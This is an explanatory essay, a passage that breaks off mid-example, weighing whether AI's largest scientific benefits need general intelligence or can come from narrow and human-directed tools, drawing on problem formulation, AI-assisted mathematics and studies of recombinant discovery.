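# Do the largest benefits of AI require general intelligence?

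## What is claimed, and what the words mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns how to do a task from data or experience, instead of following a programmer's step-by-step instructions. Until a few years ago, nearly every AI system did one kind of task, such as recognising images, playing Go or predicting the shapes of proteins. The largest AI companies want to build a machine that can do almost any mental work a person can. To explain why, they point to benefits such as cures for most diseases or a century of scientific progress in a decade. Some researchers who regard such machines as dangerous reply that specialised tools would deliver most of those benefits.

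Whether they are right depends at least as much on how research works as on how AI works. In particular, it depends on what finding a cure involves and how much of that work scientists can do themselves once they have good tools. The dispute is harder to follow because people on opposite sides use "tool" and "transformative" to mean different things.

### Narrow and general, tool and agent

A narrow (or bounded) AI system handles one domain or a small set of tasks and cannot take up others until someone redesigns or retrains it. The usual example is AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts protein structures. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, prefers the older example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. He says it will never learn to sort mail, however often someone demonstrates it, whereas an average person can become a cook, a driver or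 a babysitter with a little teaching.

The person in that comparison has general intelligence, the ability to perform, or quickly learn, most of the cognitive tasks people can do, including unfamiliar ones. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine with that ability, but writers differ on how capable the machine must be. In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025) reserves "full" AGI for a system that matches top human experts at essentially every cognitive task, and points out that no single person meets that standard.

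Today's large language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, fit neither description well. They are general-purpose models, meaning that they attempt a wide range of tasks, whether or not they match people at all of them. They can do many things that nobody explicitly trained them to do, and can learn some new tasks while they are being used.

A system's independence is separate from its breadth. A tool returns results that people act on, while an agent plans and acts by itself. A bot that bids in auctions is a very narrow agent, and a small language model that only answers questions is a fairly general tool.

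The debate now compares specialist tools, general-purpose models that people direct, and autonomous systems at or above human level, so a simple contrast between narrow and general AI no longer covers the options. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek note in their *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”* that a 2019 volume on the economics of AI dealt mostly with narrow systems, and that general-purpose models and agents have appeared since. If a chemist steers a language model through a problem and gets a new result, that counts against both the view that specialist tools are enough and the view that progress needs full autonomy.

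### What counts as transformative

Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced the definition that most later writers start from. Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, called AI transformative if it sets off a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. A more detailed version gives AI three ways to qualify:

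- It could carry out all the functions of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that drives such a transition.
- It could do, at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs or more than half of world wages in 2016.
- It could drive the transition directly, through something like surveillance or autonomous weapons.

Karnofsky said explicitly that such a system need not be an AGI, because its impact might come from a few domains in which it outperforms people. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) supports the choice of word, arguing that terms such as "human-level AI" imply that only human-like or sufficiently general systems deserve much concern.

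In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) counts AI as transformative when it makes progress towards some outcome ten times faster. He bases this threshold on the industrial revolution, which raised growth to roughly 10 to 20 times its rate before 1700. The outcome can be as broad as productivity across the economy or as narrow as survival with one heart condition, so AI could transform one field without changing neighbouring fields much. A transformative benefit, then, is a gain on the scale of those two revolutions, or a roughly tenfold rise in the rate of progress towards some outcome.

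That is a very high bar. Jones calculates that if AI raised annual productivity growth only from 1.8% to 2.6%, living standards after 150 years would be about fifty times today's. Narrow tools could therefore fall short of a tenfold acceleration and still bring large benefits.

Some definitions of transformative AI settle the question without evidence. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) defines it as software with which unaided machines perform every economically valuable task better than humans, so transformative AI must be general by definition. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *ETAI White Paper* (2024) keeps Karnofsky's definition but adds that the transition happens over a much shorter period than the earlier revolutions did. This definition emphasizes speed and leaves open how general the AI must be.

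### Amodei's case for powerful AI

The best-known picture of what a broad system might do for people comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude. Amodei avoids the term AGI and writes of "powerful AI", a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to do anything a person can do through a computer, and able to work alone on a task for days or weeks. Millions of copies would run at ten to a hundred times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". A follow-up essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, uses the same image and puts the country's population at 50 million.

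The essay bears most directly on narrow tools in its discussion of biology. Amodei describes a "virtual biologist" that does everything biologists do, including inventing new measurement methods and directing experiments, either through laboratory robots or by telling people what to run, as the head of a laboratory tells graduate students. He rejects the assumption, which he attributes to many biologists, that AI can analyse their data better but cannot produce more data or improve its quality.

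The argument for a large speed-up starts from the claim that perhaps one major discovery a year, typically a new technique for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of progress in biology. Amodei believes that many more talented researchers could raise the rate of such discoveries tenfold or more. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck (although reputation and good funding would produce the same pattern). Some discoveries were made long after they became possible. Scientists had known of CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that it could serve as a general gene editor. Successful projects also often began small, which suggests that lack of money was not what held them back. And since many discoveries do not depend on one another, many researchers could pursue them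 at once.

Amodei thinks other factors limit what intelligence can achieve. The essay borrows the economic idea of marginal returns to a factor of production. For example, an air force short of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei proposes considering "marginal returns to intelligence" in the same way, by working out how much being smarter helps with a given task and what else then limits progress. The possible limits are the speed of the physical world, missing data, systems too complex or chaotic to predict, human constraints such as laws and the rules for clinical trials, and the laws of physics. In biology, cells take time to grow, and many experiments have to be done in sequence. Amodei therefore guesses that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, but is very sceptical that 100 years of progress could happen in one.

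A former biologist made these estimates and presented them as guesses. They are reasonable support for the claim that biology could use far more good researchers, but they do not show that the researchers have to be machines, or that one machine has to be good at everything.

### The replies

Yampolskiy has held the opposing view for more than a decade. In the book *Artificial Superintelligence* (2015), Yampolskiy's position was that AI expert in one domain could provide most conceivable benefits without AGI. In a *Q&A* with UofL News (2024), Yampolskiy gave developing a drug and driving a car as examples, and added that narrow tools could cure ageing. On the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), Yampolskiy again supported narrow, helpful AI tools and opposed general superintelligent agents. The word "most" allows for exceptions, and free physical and cognitive labour, which Yampolskiy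 also looked forward to in the 2024 interview, may be one. It is hard to see how narrow systems would supply that labour unless there were a great many of them.

Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, goes further. He told a conference in Lisbon that AGI is "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable", as Nextgov reported in *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024). In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), written partly as a reply to Amodei, he argues that "tool AI" can accomplish almost everything people are currently excited about, from safer roads to better energy technology. He defines tool AI as AI that people can control and that helps them accomplish specific goals. That definition doesn't limit how wide a range of tasks the AI can do, so it excludes AGI only because nobody yet knows how to control one.

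Aguirre, a physicist who also helps lead the Future of Life Institute, has worked out the position in most detail. Aguirre objects to systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. A system with one of these properties is the least worrying, and a system with two needs care. Aguirre's "Tool AI" can therefore include a smart, general system that only answers questions, or a general one at human level but no higher. In *Engineering the future*, the chapter on what to build instead, Aguirre argues that better nuclear physics does not require an artificial nuclear physicist, because the world already has nuclear physicists. They and biologists need powerful tools. Developers could also combine components, none of them close to AGI, into a highly general and highly capable system that people still control.

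Of these three critics, only Yampolskiy defends narrow AI in the strict sense. Tegmark and Aguirre defend AI that stays under human control, some of which would be quite general. Tegmark counts the Nobel Prize for AlphaFold as a success for tool AI. Amodei also cites AlphaFold, but he calls it a "narrow tool in a narrow domain" and takes it as proof of principle for something much wider.

### The argument in steps

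None of these writers sets the case for general AI out as a formal argument, but it needs something like the following premises.

1. Needs: transformative benefits depend on certain functions, such as choosing which question to ask, joining findings from distant fields, designing experiments, and getting through a mass of small and varied tasks.
2. Tools: narrow tools cannot perform some of these functions.
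3. People: human beings cannot perform them at the scale or speed that the benefits require.

The conclusion that the benefits need general AI follows only if nothing else could produce them, and there are at least two other candidates. One is a collection of bounded tools that together cover what no single tool can. Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes on the future of technology, has developed this possibility at length. The other is a general-purpose model under human direction. If that were enough, the benefits would require a machine with broad abilities, but not autonomy or human-level ability in every area.

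Karnofsky's remark about a small number of domains weakens the needs premise, since a large enough advance in one domain might not require most of the list. The physician Emilia Javorsky's objection that cures are not held up by a lack of intelligence also weakens the premise.

Yampolskiy denies the tools premise outright. Aguirre gives a reason to doubt the premise: for nearly any discrete, well-defined task that a person can do, developers can probably construct a score and train a narrow system to beat people at it. AI's record at games and image recognition supports this strong claim. But the claim covers only well-defined tasks, and in research, deciding what the task is and what counts as doing it well is often the hard part.

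It is also unclear how wide a domain can be. An AI that did everything a biologist does and nothing else would count as narrow if biology is one domain. But a biologist's work includes statistics, writing, buying equipment and supervising people, and a system that could do all of that could probably do a good deal outside biology. Karnofsky's artificial scientist raises the same problem. Some of the disagreement over the tools premise is therefore only about what to call such a system.

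Aguirre mainly disputes the people premise, arguing that there are already millions of capable scientists who can supply the judgement that tools lack. But the premise concerns scale and speed, and Aguirre concedes that without AGI, curing all diseases will take longer and that this is "a real cost".

### Necessity, speed and convergence

That concession matters because the sentence "the largest benefits need general intelligence" can mean three different things.

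On the necessity reading, only AGI could ever produce the benefits. Tegmark denies this when he calls AGI unnecessary. It is the easiest version to refute, since a single transformative benefit produced by people using narrow tools would refute it. To support it, someone would have to identify a function the benefits require and show why no combination of tools and institutions could perform it. Amodei's essay contains no such argument. He forecasts that powerful AI would compress into 5 to 10 years the progress human biologists would otherwise have made in 50 to 100, which assumes that they would eventually make that progress without it.

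Amodei claims that other routes would bring the same benefits, but decades later. Tegmark and Aguirre mostly accept that other routes would be slower, but dispute how much the extra speed is worth. Tegmark writes that if beneficial AGI takes another couple of decades, it will be worth the wait. The length of the delay is an empirical question, and the relevant evidence is how time in research is spent. Faster thinking would help a great deal if most of that time goes on thinking, reading and planning, but much less if it goes on waiting for cells to grow and patients to enrol. A fair test would compare an autonomous system with scientists who already have both specialist tools and a good language model.

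Convergence differs from the others because it concerns what happens to narrow systems as they improve. It is the idea that a narrow system becomes general if it is improved far enough, so nobody can have a very powerful narrow tool without general abilities as well. The essayist Gwern Branwen and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have put forward versions of it. The best evidence for it, which Aguirre describes, comes from language models. Developers trained GPT-4 on the seemingly single task of predicting text, but a model can only do this well by learning something about many of the human activities that produce text.

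Chess programs, by contrast, became far better than any human player and still only play chess. The difference seems to depend more on how much of the world the training task covers than on how much effort goes into improving the system. Drug discovery is somewhere between chess and text. Convergence would gain support if systems trained for drug discovery started to acquire abilities well outside chemistry and biology as they improved, and would lose some if they only got better at finding drugs.

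## Choosing and framing the problem

A chess program starts with a fully defined problem, because the rules specify the legal moves and what counts as winning. Researchers seldom start with one, and the most common argument that narrow tools need a broader intelligence around them rests on this difference. A solver can only work on a problem that someone has already put into solvable form. The argument holds that this takes wide knowledge of the field, of neighbouring fields and of what people want from an answer. Albert Einstein and Leopold Infeld argued for the importance of formulation in *The Evolution of Physics* (1938), rating it above solving the problem because the solution may need only technical skill.

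Formulating a problem involves at least four tasks: noticing a gap in what people know or can do, choosing the variables to describe it with, setting a measure of success, and judging whether an answer would be worth the effort. People can agree on one of these and disagree on the next. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley compared the travel times of light along two perpendicular paths. If the Earth was moving through an ether that carried light, the times should have differed slightly, but they found no such difference. Physicists could all see the gap, but they framed it differently. As Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts, Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that objects moving through it shorten in the direction of travel, which cancels the expected signal. Einstein dropped the ether and worked out what space and time must be like if everyone measures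 the same speed of light. Both accounts fitted the measurement, but Einstein's framing led to general relativity.

Choosing a measure of success is also harder than it looks. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) makes five attempts to state what mathematicians want from problem solving. The first, "solve as many unsolved problems as possible", rewards wrong proofs. The second requires proofs to be verified, but still allows correct proofs that nobody understands. The third adds clear communication, the fourth adds acceptance by other mathematicians, and the fifth adds a place in the standard theory of the field. Software could pursue the first two goals more or less as they stand, but preferring the fifth requires a view about what mathematics is for.

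### BACON and Kepler's third law

The oldest test case for automating any of this is BACON, a series of programs that search for laws in tables of numbers. Pat Langley, Herbert Simon, Gary Bradshaw and Jan Żytkow described them in *Scientific Discovery* (1987). The simplest version follows three rules. If a quantity stays constant, the program records that as a law. If two quantities rise together, it computes their ratio. If one rises as the other falls, it computes their product.

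Suppose the program receives each planet's distance from the Sun, D, in units of the Earth's distance, and the time it takes to go round, P, in years. D and P rise together, so it computes D/P. That ratio falls as D rises, so it multiplies the two and gets D²/P. This new quantity rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies again:

$$\frac{D}{P} \times \frac{D^2}{P} = \frac{D^3}{P^2}$$

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
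|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.606 | 0.621 | 0.998 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.235 | 1.000 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.439 | 2.282 | 1.001 |

The last column is constant to within a small tolerance, and the program stops. It has found Kepler's third law of planetary motion in three steps.

In *High-Level Perception, Representation, and Analogy* (1992), David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter objected that people had done the hard part before BACON started. BACON received two columns of relevant numbers. Johannes Kepler had records of where the planets appeared in the sky, seen from a planet that was itself moving, and had spent years trying to explain the planets' spacing with the five regular solids. Langley and colleagues had attributed some of Kepler's thirteen years to sleep and daily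 chores, but Chalmers, French and Hofstadter doubted that he would have needed that long if he had started with a neat table of distances and periods.

Yulin Qin and Simon (1990) gave fourteen people the planetary data without saying what the numbers represented, and four found Kepler's law. Simon took such results as evidence that discovery uses ordinary problem-solving methods. They support the critics at least as well, because if more than a quarter of volunteers can find the law once someone has chosen the variables, choosing them was probably what took Kepler so long.

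Simon replied more broadly that finding a problem is itself a kind of search. In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973), he describes an architect who starts designing a house without a definite problem. The architect recalls one requirement, solves a small and fairly definite piece of the design, and in doing so finds the next piece. A researcher might search through possible questions in the same way, using rules of thumb about which look promising.

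Douglas Lenat had a program doing something like this by 1976. AM started with about a hundred elementary mathematical concepts and some 250 rules for making new ones and scoring how interesting they were. It arrived at prime numbers and at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. But Lenat and John Seely Brown later concluded, in *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work* (1984), that much of AM's success was due to Lisp, the programming language it was written in. A small change to a short Lisp program often happens to produce another meaningful piece of mathematics.

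So Simon may well have been right that search could in principle handle every part of formulating a problem. But a search needs a space of possibilities and a score to guide it, and people supplied both for BACON and AM. To supply its own, a system would need a great deal of information about which questions have been worth asking. No program of the 1980s had that much, but large language models might, because they are trained on text from almost every field.

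### Half a century of work before AlphaFold

AlphaFold solved a problem that people had framed well long before DeepMind wrote any code. In the 1960s the biochemist Christian Anfinsen showed that an unfolded protein can refold on its own, which implied that its sequence of amino acids determines its shape. This gave the problem an input, the sequence, and an output, the shape. From 1971 the Protein Data Bank collected the structures that experimenters worked out, and it held about 170,000 by the time DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2. In 1994 John Moult and colleagues started CASP, a contest in which teams predict structures that experimenters have found but not yet published. Its main score, from 0 to 100, measures roughly how much of the protein a team has put in the right place. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of 92.4, at a time when researchers regarded about 90 as comparable to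 an experimental result.

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and shared the Nobel Prize for this work, said in his 2024 Nobel lecture that he looks for problems with an enormous number of possible solutions, a clear objective, and plenty of data or a good simulator. Anfinsen, the Data Bank and CASP had provided roughly these conditions. Hassabis made another judgement when he picked proteins from the list of candidates.

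AlphaFold gives some support to defenders of narrow tools, since it involved no AGI and one good framing served an entire field. Quicker framing might not have shortened the fifty years by much, because biologists understood the question by the early 1970s and then waited for structures, gene sequences and faster computers. The framing also left out part of what many people meant by "the protein folding problem", since AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape but does not show how the chain folds into it.

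### Research ideas from language models

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto reported the first large blinded comparison of AI and expert research ideas. They recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle language, to write one proposal each on one of seven topics, such as reducing bias or improving factual accuracy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced proposals on the same topics. A language model rewrote all the proposals in a uniform style so that the writing would not reveal the source, and 79 experts scored them without knowing which ones came from AI. On a ten-point scale, the AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The AI ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

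The human proposals were not the experts' best work. Most of the experts came up with their idea specifically for the study, and on average they ranked it in the top 43% of their own ideas. The model generated 4,000 ideas per topic, but only about 5% were distinct, so it relied on a filter to find the good ones. The researchers had already chosen the topics and the type of method, so the model was proposing questions within limits they had set.

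In 2025 the same three researchers tested whether the ideas would score as well after being carried out, in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*. Each of 43 experts spent more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea and wrote a short paper on the results. New reviewers, again blinded, scored the papers. Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI ideas lost their lead, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures, although 43 projects are too few to establish that the human ideas were better.

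Claude 3.5 Sonnet is more than two years old, so neither result is much evidence of how good current models are. The finding about judging an idea's worth should last, though. Experts who read a proposal could not reliably predict how it would turn out, and they overrated the model's ideas more than those written by experts. Any experiment that stops at the proposal stage, with any model, is open to the same mistake.

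Mathematicians have set a stricter standard, the Birch Test, which Yang-Hui He describes in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026). It is named after Bryan Birch, a number theorist who helped find a major open conjecture by plotting computer data in the early 1960s. To pass, an AI must produce a conjecture without human steering, and the conjecture must be precise enough for people to state exactly and hard and interesting enough for mathematicians to work on. In He's judgement, no major AI conjecture has yet passed. The closest is a wave-like pattern in data about elliptic curves, which He helped find. Number theorists are still working on it, but it fails the test because people steered the discovery. DeepMind researchers used a neural network to find new relations among knots, but He considers that result too easy to pass because they could prove it themselves.

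That last verdict shows that the test can penalize an AI for being good at proofs. The better the AI is at proving things, the more of its own conjectures it will prove immediately, and these will then look too easy to count.

### The mathematics of autumn 2026

By autumn 2026, AI was proving many mathematical results. On 6 October OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released 722 papers addressing 372 open problems. One of them proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot posed in 2002 and which implies that, for many optimisation problems, no practical method can approximate the best solution even slightly better than the standard methods do. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, Bernhard Riemann's 1859 conjecture about how regularly the prime numbers are spread. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson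 (2026) reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof consists of 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

People had posed these problems and most of the others. Quanta Magazine traced AI's greatest mathematical successes up to then to questions left by Paul Erdős. Nearly all the results of the summer, according to He, came from serious mathematicians who knew what to ask and could recognise an answer. The exception was an amateur with school-level mathematics who got a correct proof of another Erdős problem, but even that problem came from a curated list.

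Some of the proofs nevertheless contain ideas that nobody had thought of. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, read the proof on the night of its release. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) includes messages in which Moshkovitz says the proof introduces "a completely new bizarre code", meaning a way to encode information with redundancy. The code has a strange recursive structure and resembles neither of the two codes that specialists might have expected. In the same release, a faster method for multiplying matrices took a completely different approach from its predecessors. Another paper answered a question about quantum computing that Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg had posed in 2007, and the answer was the opposite of what most experts expected.

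This bears on the dispute over BACON. A long proof is a chain of smaller problems, and its writer must choose which intermediate statements to aim for and which objects to define. The new code is a choice of variables in the sense that Chalmers and colleagues meant, and nobody gave it to the model. Simon's view that formulation is search looks much stronger than it did in 1992, at least for this task. But it was Khot who noticed the gap and judged that it mattered. Success was also unusually simple to measure, because a proof either passes the checker or fails.

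Alpöge and Claude shared the choice of route in the Riemann proof. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge began with an easier setting and then moved the work to another, in which he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude came up with a key step near the end. Neal McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". In an earlier attempt, Anthropic had asked Claude for a proof. Claude failed, but it produced a related new result as an "unintended byproduct", offered to write it up as a paper, and recommended that a number theorist check it. Claude had evidently recognized that a result other than its target was worth reporting, which is a small but real instance of judging worth.

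AI has produced hundreds of answers but few good questions. Models may be worse at asking, but users have mostly requested answers, which bring immediate credit and which a computer can check. Other people must work on a conjecture for months or years before its value is clear, and most of the models capable of this mathematics are less than a year old. So the fact that nothing has passed the Birch Test is weak evidence that AI can't ask good questions. Some of He's colleagues think AI will never be creative enough to open up new fields. He is more neutral, because he thinks solving open problems already takes creativity. Tao cautions that building theories matters at least as much as solving problems and needs a separate analysis.

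AI may be able to deliver its largest benefits while people keep choosing the questions. All these systems are general-purpose models, so their success does not show that narrow tools suffice, but it does show how far a broad model can go on questions that people have framed. Moshkovitz imagines a mathematics that is "heavenly if you have vision/creative ideas" for AI to check and implement. Theoretical physics has seen a similar division of labour, which Anthropic (2026) summed up as "humans identify the problem, models simplify and generalize".

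People may struggle to supply problems fast enough, however. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level problems with known answers, the best models went from solving almost none in April 2025 to about 90% by summer 2026. He concludes that AI can now solve a typical research problem nine times out of ten "so long as it is well defined". The organisers therefore needed open problems. In May 2026 they brought together 500 mathematicians and physicists in five cities to write some, and accepted about fifty. About three months later, AI had solved five of these alone, and people working with AI had solved another five. Fifty problems is a small number for 500 experts to produce, although the organisers were selecting for a particular kind and mathematicians have a large stock of older ones. Few questions outside mathematics are stated so precisely, so turning a concern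 into a definite problem could be a larger share of the work there.

### General relativity from the library of 1911

Hassabis has proposed a more direct test: training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can come up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. He proposed it as a test of general AI at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon'*, reports that Hassabis now expects AGI within two to three years.

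Tom Zahavy, also of Google DeepMind, predicts that the current kind of model will fail. *LLMs can’t jump* (Zahavy, 2026) divides reasoning into deduction, which draws consequences from premises, induction, which generalises from many cases, and abduction, which invents a hypothesis to explain something. Einstein had too little data for induction, and nobody can deduce the premises of a theory, so general relativity needed abduction. Zahavy grants that a language model given Einstein's premises could plausibly do the rest, but holds that it is "structurally incapable" of inventing them. He wrote this in January. The new constructions of the autumn make it riskier to call any kind of invention structurally impossible for these models, but they do not refute him, because a proof checker could confirm that they worked, whereas Einstein had no such check.

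Early attempts at the experiment have mostly failed. The independent researcher Michael Hla trained a model on text from before 1900 and gave it descriptions of puzzling observations, along with the thought experiment that had guided Einstein, in which a person in a closed, accelerating lift cannot tell the acceleration from gravity. According to a Chinese newspaper report, *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), the model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. But it usually imitated the phrasing of old physics books without grasping the physics, even though the lift thought experiment had already supplied part of the framing.

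The model was small, though. *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?* reports that it had 3.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training) and was trained on about 22 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes one of the largest such models, Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens published before 1930. Meta trained its 2024 Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, more than fifty times as many. If a model needs that much text to reason well, there may not be enough writing from before 1911 to run the test fairly. Telling a modern model to forget later physics does not work reliably. Later information also gets into collections of old text, and a second team's "1930" model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s.

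The choice of year also decides what the test measures. By the end of 1911, Einstein had published special relativity, argued that gravity and acceleration are equivalent, and calculated that the Sun should bend starlight. Physicists knew that Newton's gravity, which acts instantly at any distance, conflicted with special relativity, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit drifted slightly more than Newton's laws allowed. The problem had therefore already been published, along with one of the central ideas for solving it. Einstein still had to describe gravity as the curvature of space and time, and find equations for it. That was an extraordinary choice of variables, but a model that reached the same theory would not have shown that it could notice the problem on its own.

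The instructions given to the system matter as much as the cutoff date of its data. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a committee of experts pick a past breakthrough and give the system a dataset with all later knowledge removed. A system told to reconcile gravity with special relativity would be working on a problem that physicists had already framed for it. To test all four jobs, the examiners would have to provide the dataset without a question, and would need a way to score a system that posed a good question other than Einstein's.

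## Combining knowledge from distant fields

In 1911 Einstein did not know enough mathematics to write down general relativity. The theory needed a geometry of curved spaces, which Riemann had begun in the 1850s. Einstein learned of it in 1912 from his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician. On the recombinant view of discovery, most new ideas arise in roughly this way, when someone joins existing ideas that were separate. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) gives the example of the Hubble Space Telescope, whose first images were blurred. Astronomers sharpened them with existing algorithms, and doctors later used the same algorithms for early screening.

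The recombinant view supplies one of the more plausible premises in the case for general intelligence. To combine two ideas, a person has to know both, or talk to someone who knows the other. As knowledge grows, each researcher masters a smaller share of it, so more of the possible combinations involve ideas known only to different specialists. A tool trained on one field would seem to have the same limitation, while a system that had learned every field would not.

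### Counting the pairs

The economist Martin Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, built a model of economic growth in which researchers cross old ideas to get new ones, much as plant breeders cross varieties. Each of n ideas can pair with n − 1 others, and dividing by two avoids counting any pair twice, so the number of pairs is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

A hundred ideas make 4,950 pairs, and a thousand make 499,500. Suppose ten specialists each know a different hundred of those thousand ideas. Working alone, they can consider 49,500 pairs in total. The other nine-tenths of the pairs combine ideas that different specialists know.

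Real science looks even sparser. Gu and Krenn (2026), in *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs*, extracted 123,128 concepts from the scientific literature, which form about 7.6 billion pairs. Only about 2% of those pairs had appeared together in the title or abstract of any of 58 million papers, and most of the rest are presumably worthless.

That is why Weitzman concluded that growth ultimately depends less on generating new ideas than on turning an abundance of them into usable form. The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* gives an example that starts with a hundred ideas, where 1% of new pairs prove useful and become ideas that can be paired again. The number of new pairs stays manageable for several rounds, then reaches 153 million in a single round. If each test cost $1 million, the entire US GDP of 2020 would cover 21 million tests a year.

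So the number of possible pairs is weaker evidence for the value of breadth than it first appears. A short program can list all 499,500 pairs without understanding any of them, and breadth helps only if it makes someone better at judging which pairs are worth testing. No system, however capable, can check every combination. If a combination can have any number of parts, 266 ideas already allow about as many combinations as there are atoms in the observable universe. Henri Poincaré thought that mathematicians cope because sterile combinations never occur to them.

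### Unusual combinations in the citation record

If distant combinations matter, papers that contain them should have more influence. Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013) tested this on 17.9 million papers in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*. They compared how often each pair of journals in a paper's reference list occurred across science with how often it would occur if citations were shuffled at random. In 1980, for instance, papers cited the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* together with *Life Sciences* much less often than expected by chance.

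They sorted papers by how conventional each paper's typical pair was and by whether at least a tenth of its pairs were rarer than chance would predict. The table shows the percentage of each group that was among the 5% most cited papers after eight years.

| | At least a tenth of pairs unusual | Fewer unusual pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Typical pair highly conventional | 9.11 | 5.82 |
| Typical pair less conventional | 5.33 | 2.05 |

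The best results came from the 6.7% of papers that were very conventional overall but had a few unusual pairings. These papers look more like the work of a specialist borrowing from another field than of someone expert in every field. Teams also borrowed more often, with unusual pairings in half of the papers by three or more authors and 36% of those by one author.

Shi and Evans (2023), in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, measured surprise in about 20 million biomedical papers, 540,000 physics papers and 6.5 million patents. Their model learned which keywords, and which cited journals, tended to appear together in past work, and then predicted the next year's combinations. A paper counted as surprising if the model had given its combination a low probability. Biomedical papers with the most surprising combinations of cited journals were four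 times as likely as a random paper to be among the most cited 10%. Those that also had very surprising keywords were about five times as likely.

Shi and Evans also looked at where the surprises came from. Authors with varied careers did somewhat better, as did teams with varied backgrounds. The strongest predictor was what they call an expedition, in which researchers from one field publish in the journals of a distant one. The most surprising expeditions were 3.5 times as likely as a random paper to become hits. These researchers need to know their own field well and find a problem elsewhere that it can help with, which requires much less than knowing everything.

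Both studies cover only published work, and most failures leave no record, so the studies cannot show how often attempts at distant combinations succeed. A study of patents by Lee Fleming, which Bazzichi and colleagues cite, found that new components and combinations led to inventions that were less useful on average but varied more, so both failures and breakthroughs were more common. Shi and Evans also did not test whether expeditions cause the success. Perhaps only unusually good researchers get a paper past reviewers in a field that isn't theirs.

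Reference lists are also an imperfect record of where ideas come from. *Do we measure novelty when we analyze unusual combinations of cited references?* (Bornmann, Tekles and colleagues, 2019) describes interviews in which scientists traced the ideas in their landmark papers to practical problems and conversations with colleagues more than to the works they cited. The paper also compares two citation-based scores with the judgements of biomedical experts. The score derived from the work of Uzzi and colleagues mostly agreed with the experts, though a rise of one standard deviation went with only 7.47% more "new finding" labels. The other score largely failed the test. *Creativity in Science and the Link to Cited References* (2018) reports that just three journals, *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS*, accounted for 9.4% of all atypical pairs in one analysis, so such measures may partly reflect which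 journals people cite.

Finally, citations measure attention from other scientists rather than patients cured. Even within science, they can differ from other signs of importance. For example, the Nobel-winning papers in the biomedical data had surprising keywords but a less surprising mix of journals than average.

### Links that narrow tools have found

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, showed in 1986 that someone could find a medical hypothesis by connecting two sets of papers whose authors were not reading each other. His paper, *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, concerned a condition in which blood vessels in the fingers and toes narrow too much in the cold. The reasoning had three steps:

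1. Papers on fish oil (A) reported that it made blood less viscous, made platelets less likely to clump and made blood vessels less prone to constrict (B).
2. Papers on Raynaud's syndrome (C) reported that patients tended to have viscous blood, platelets that clumped and vessels that constricted (also B).
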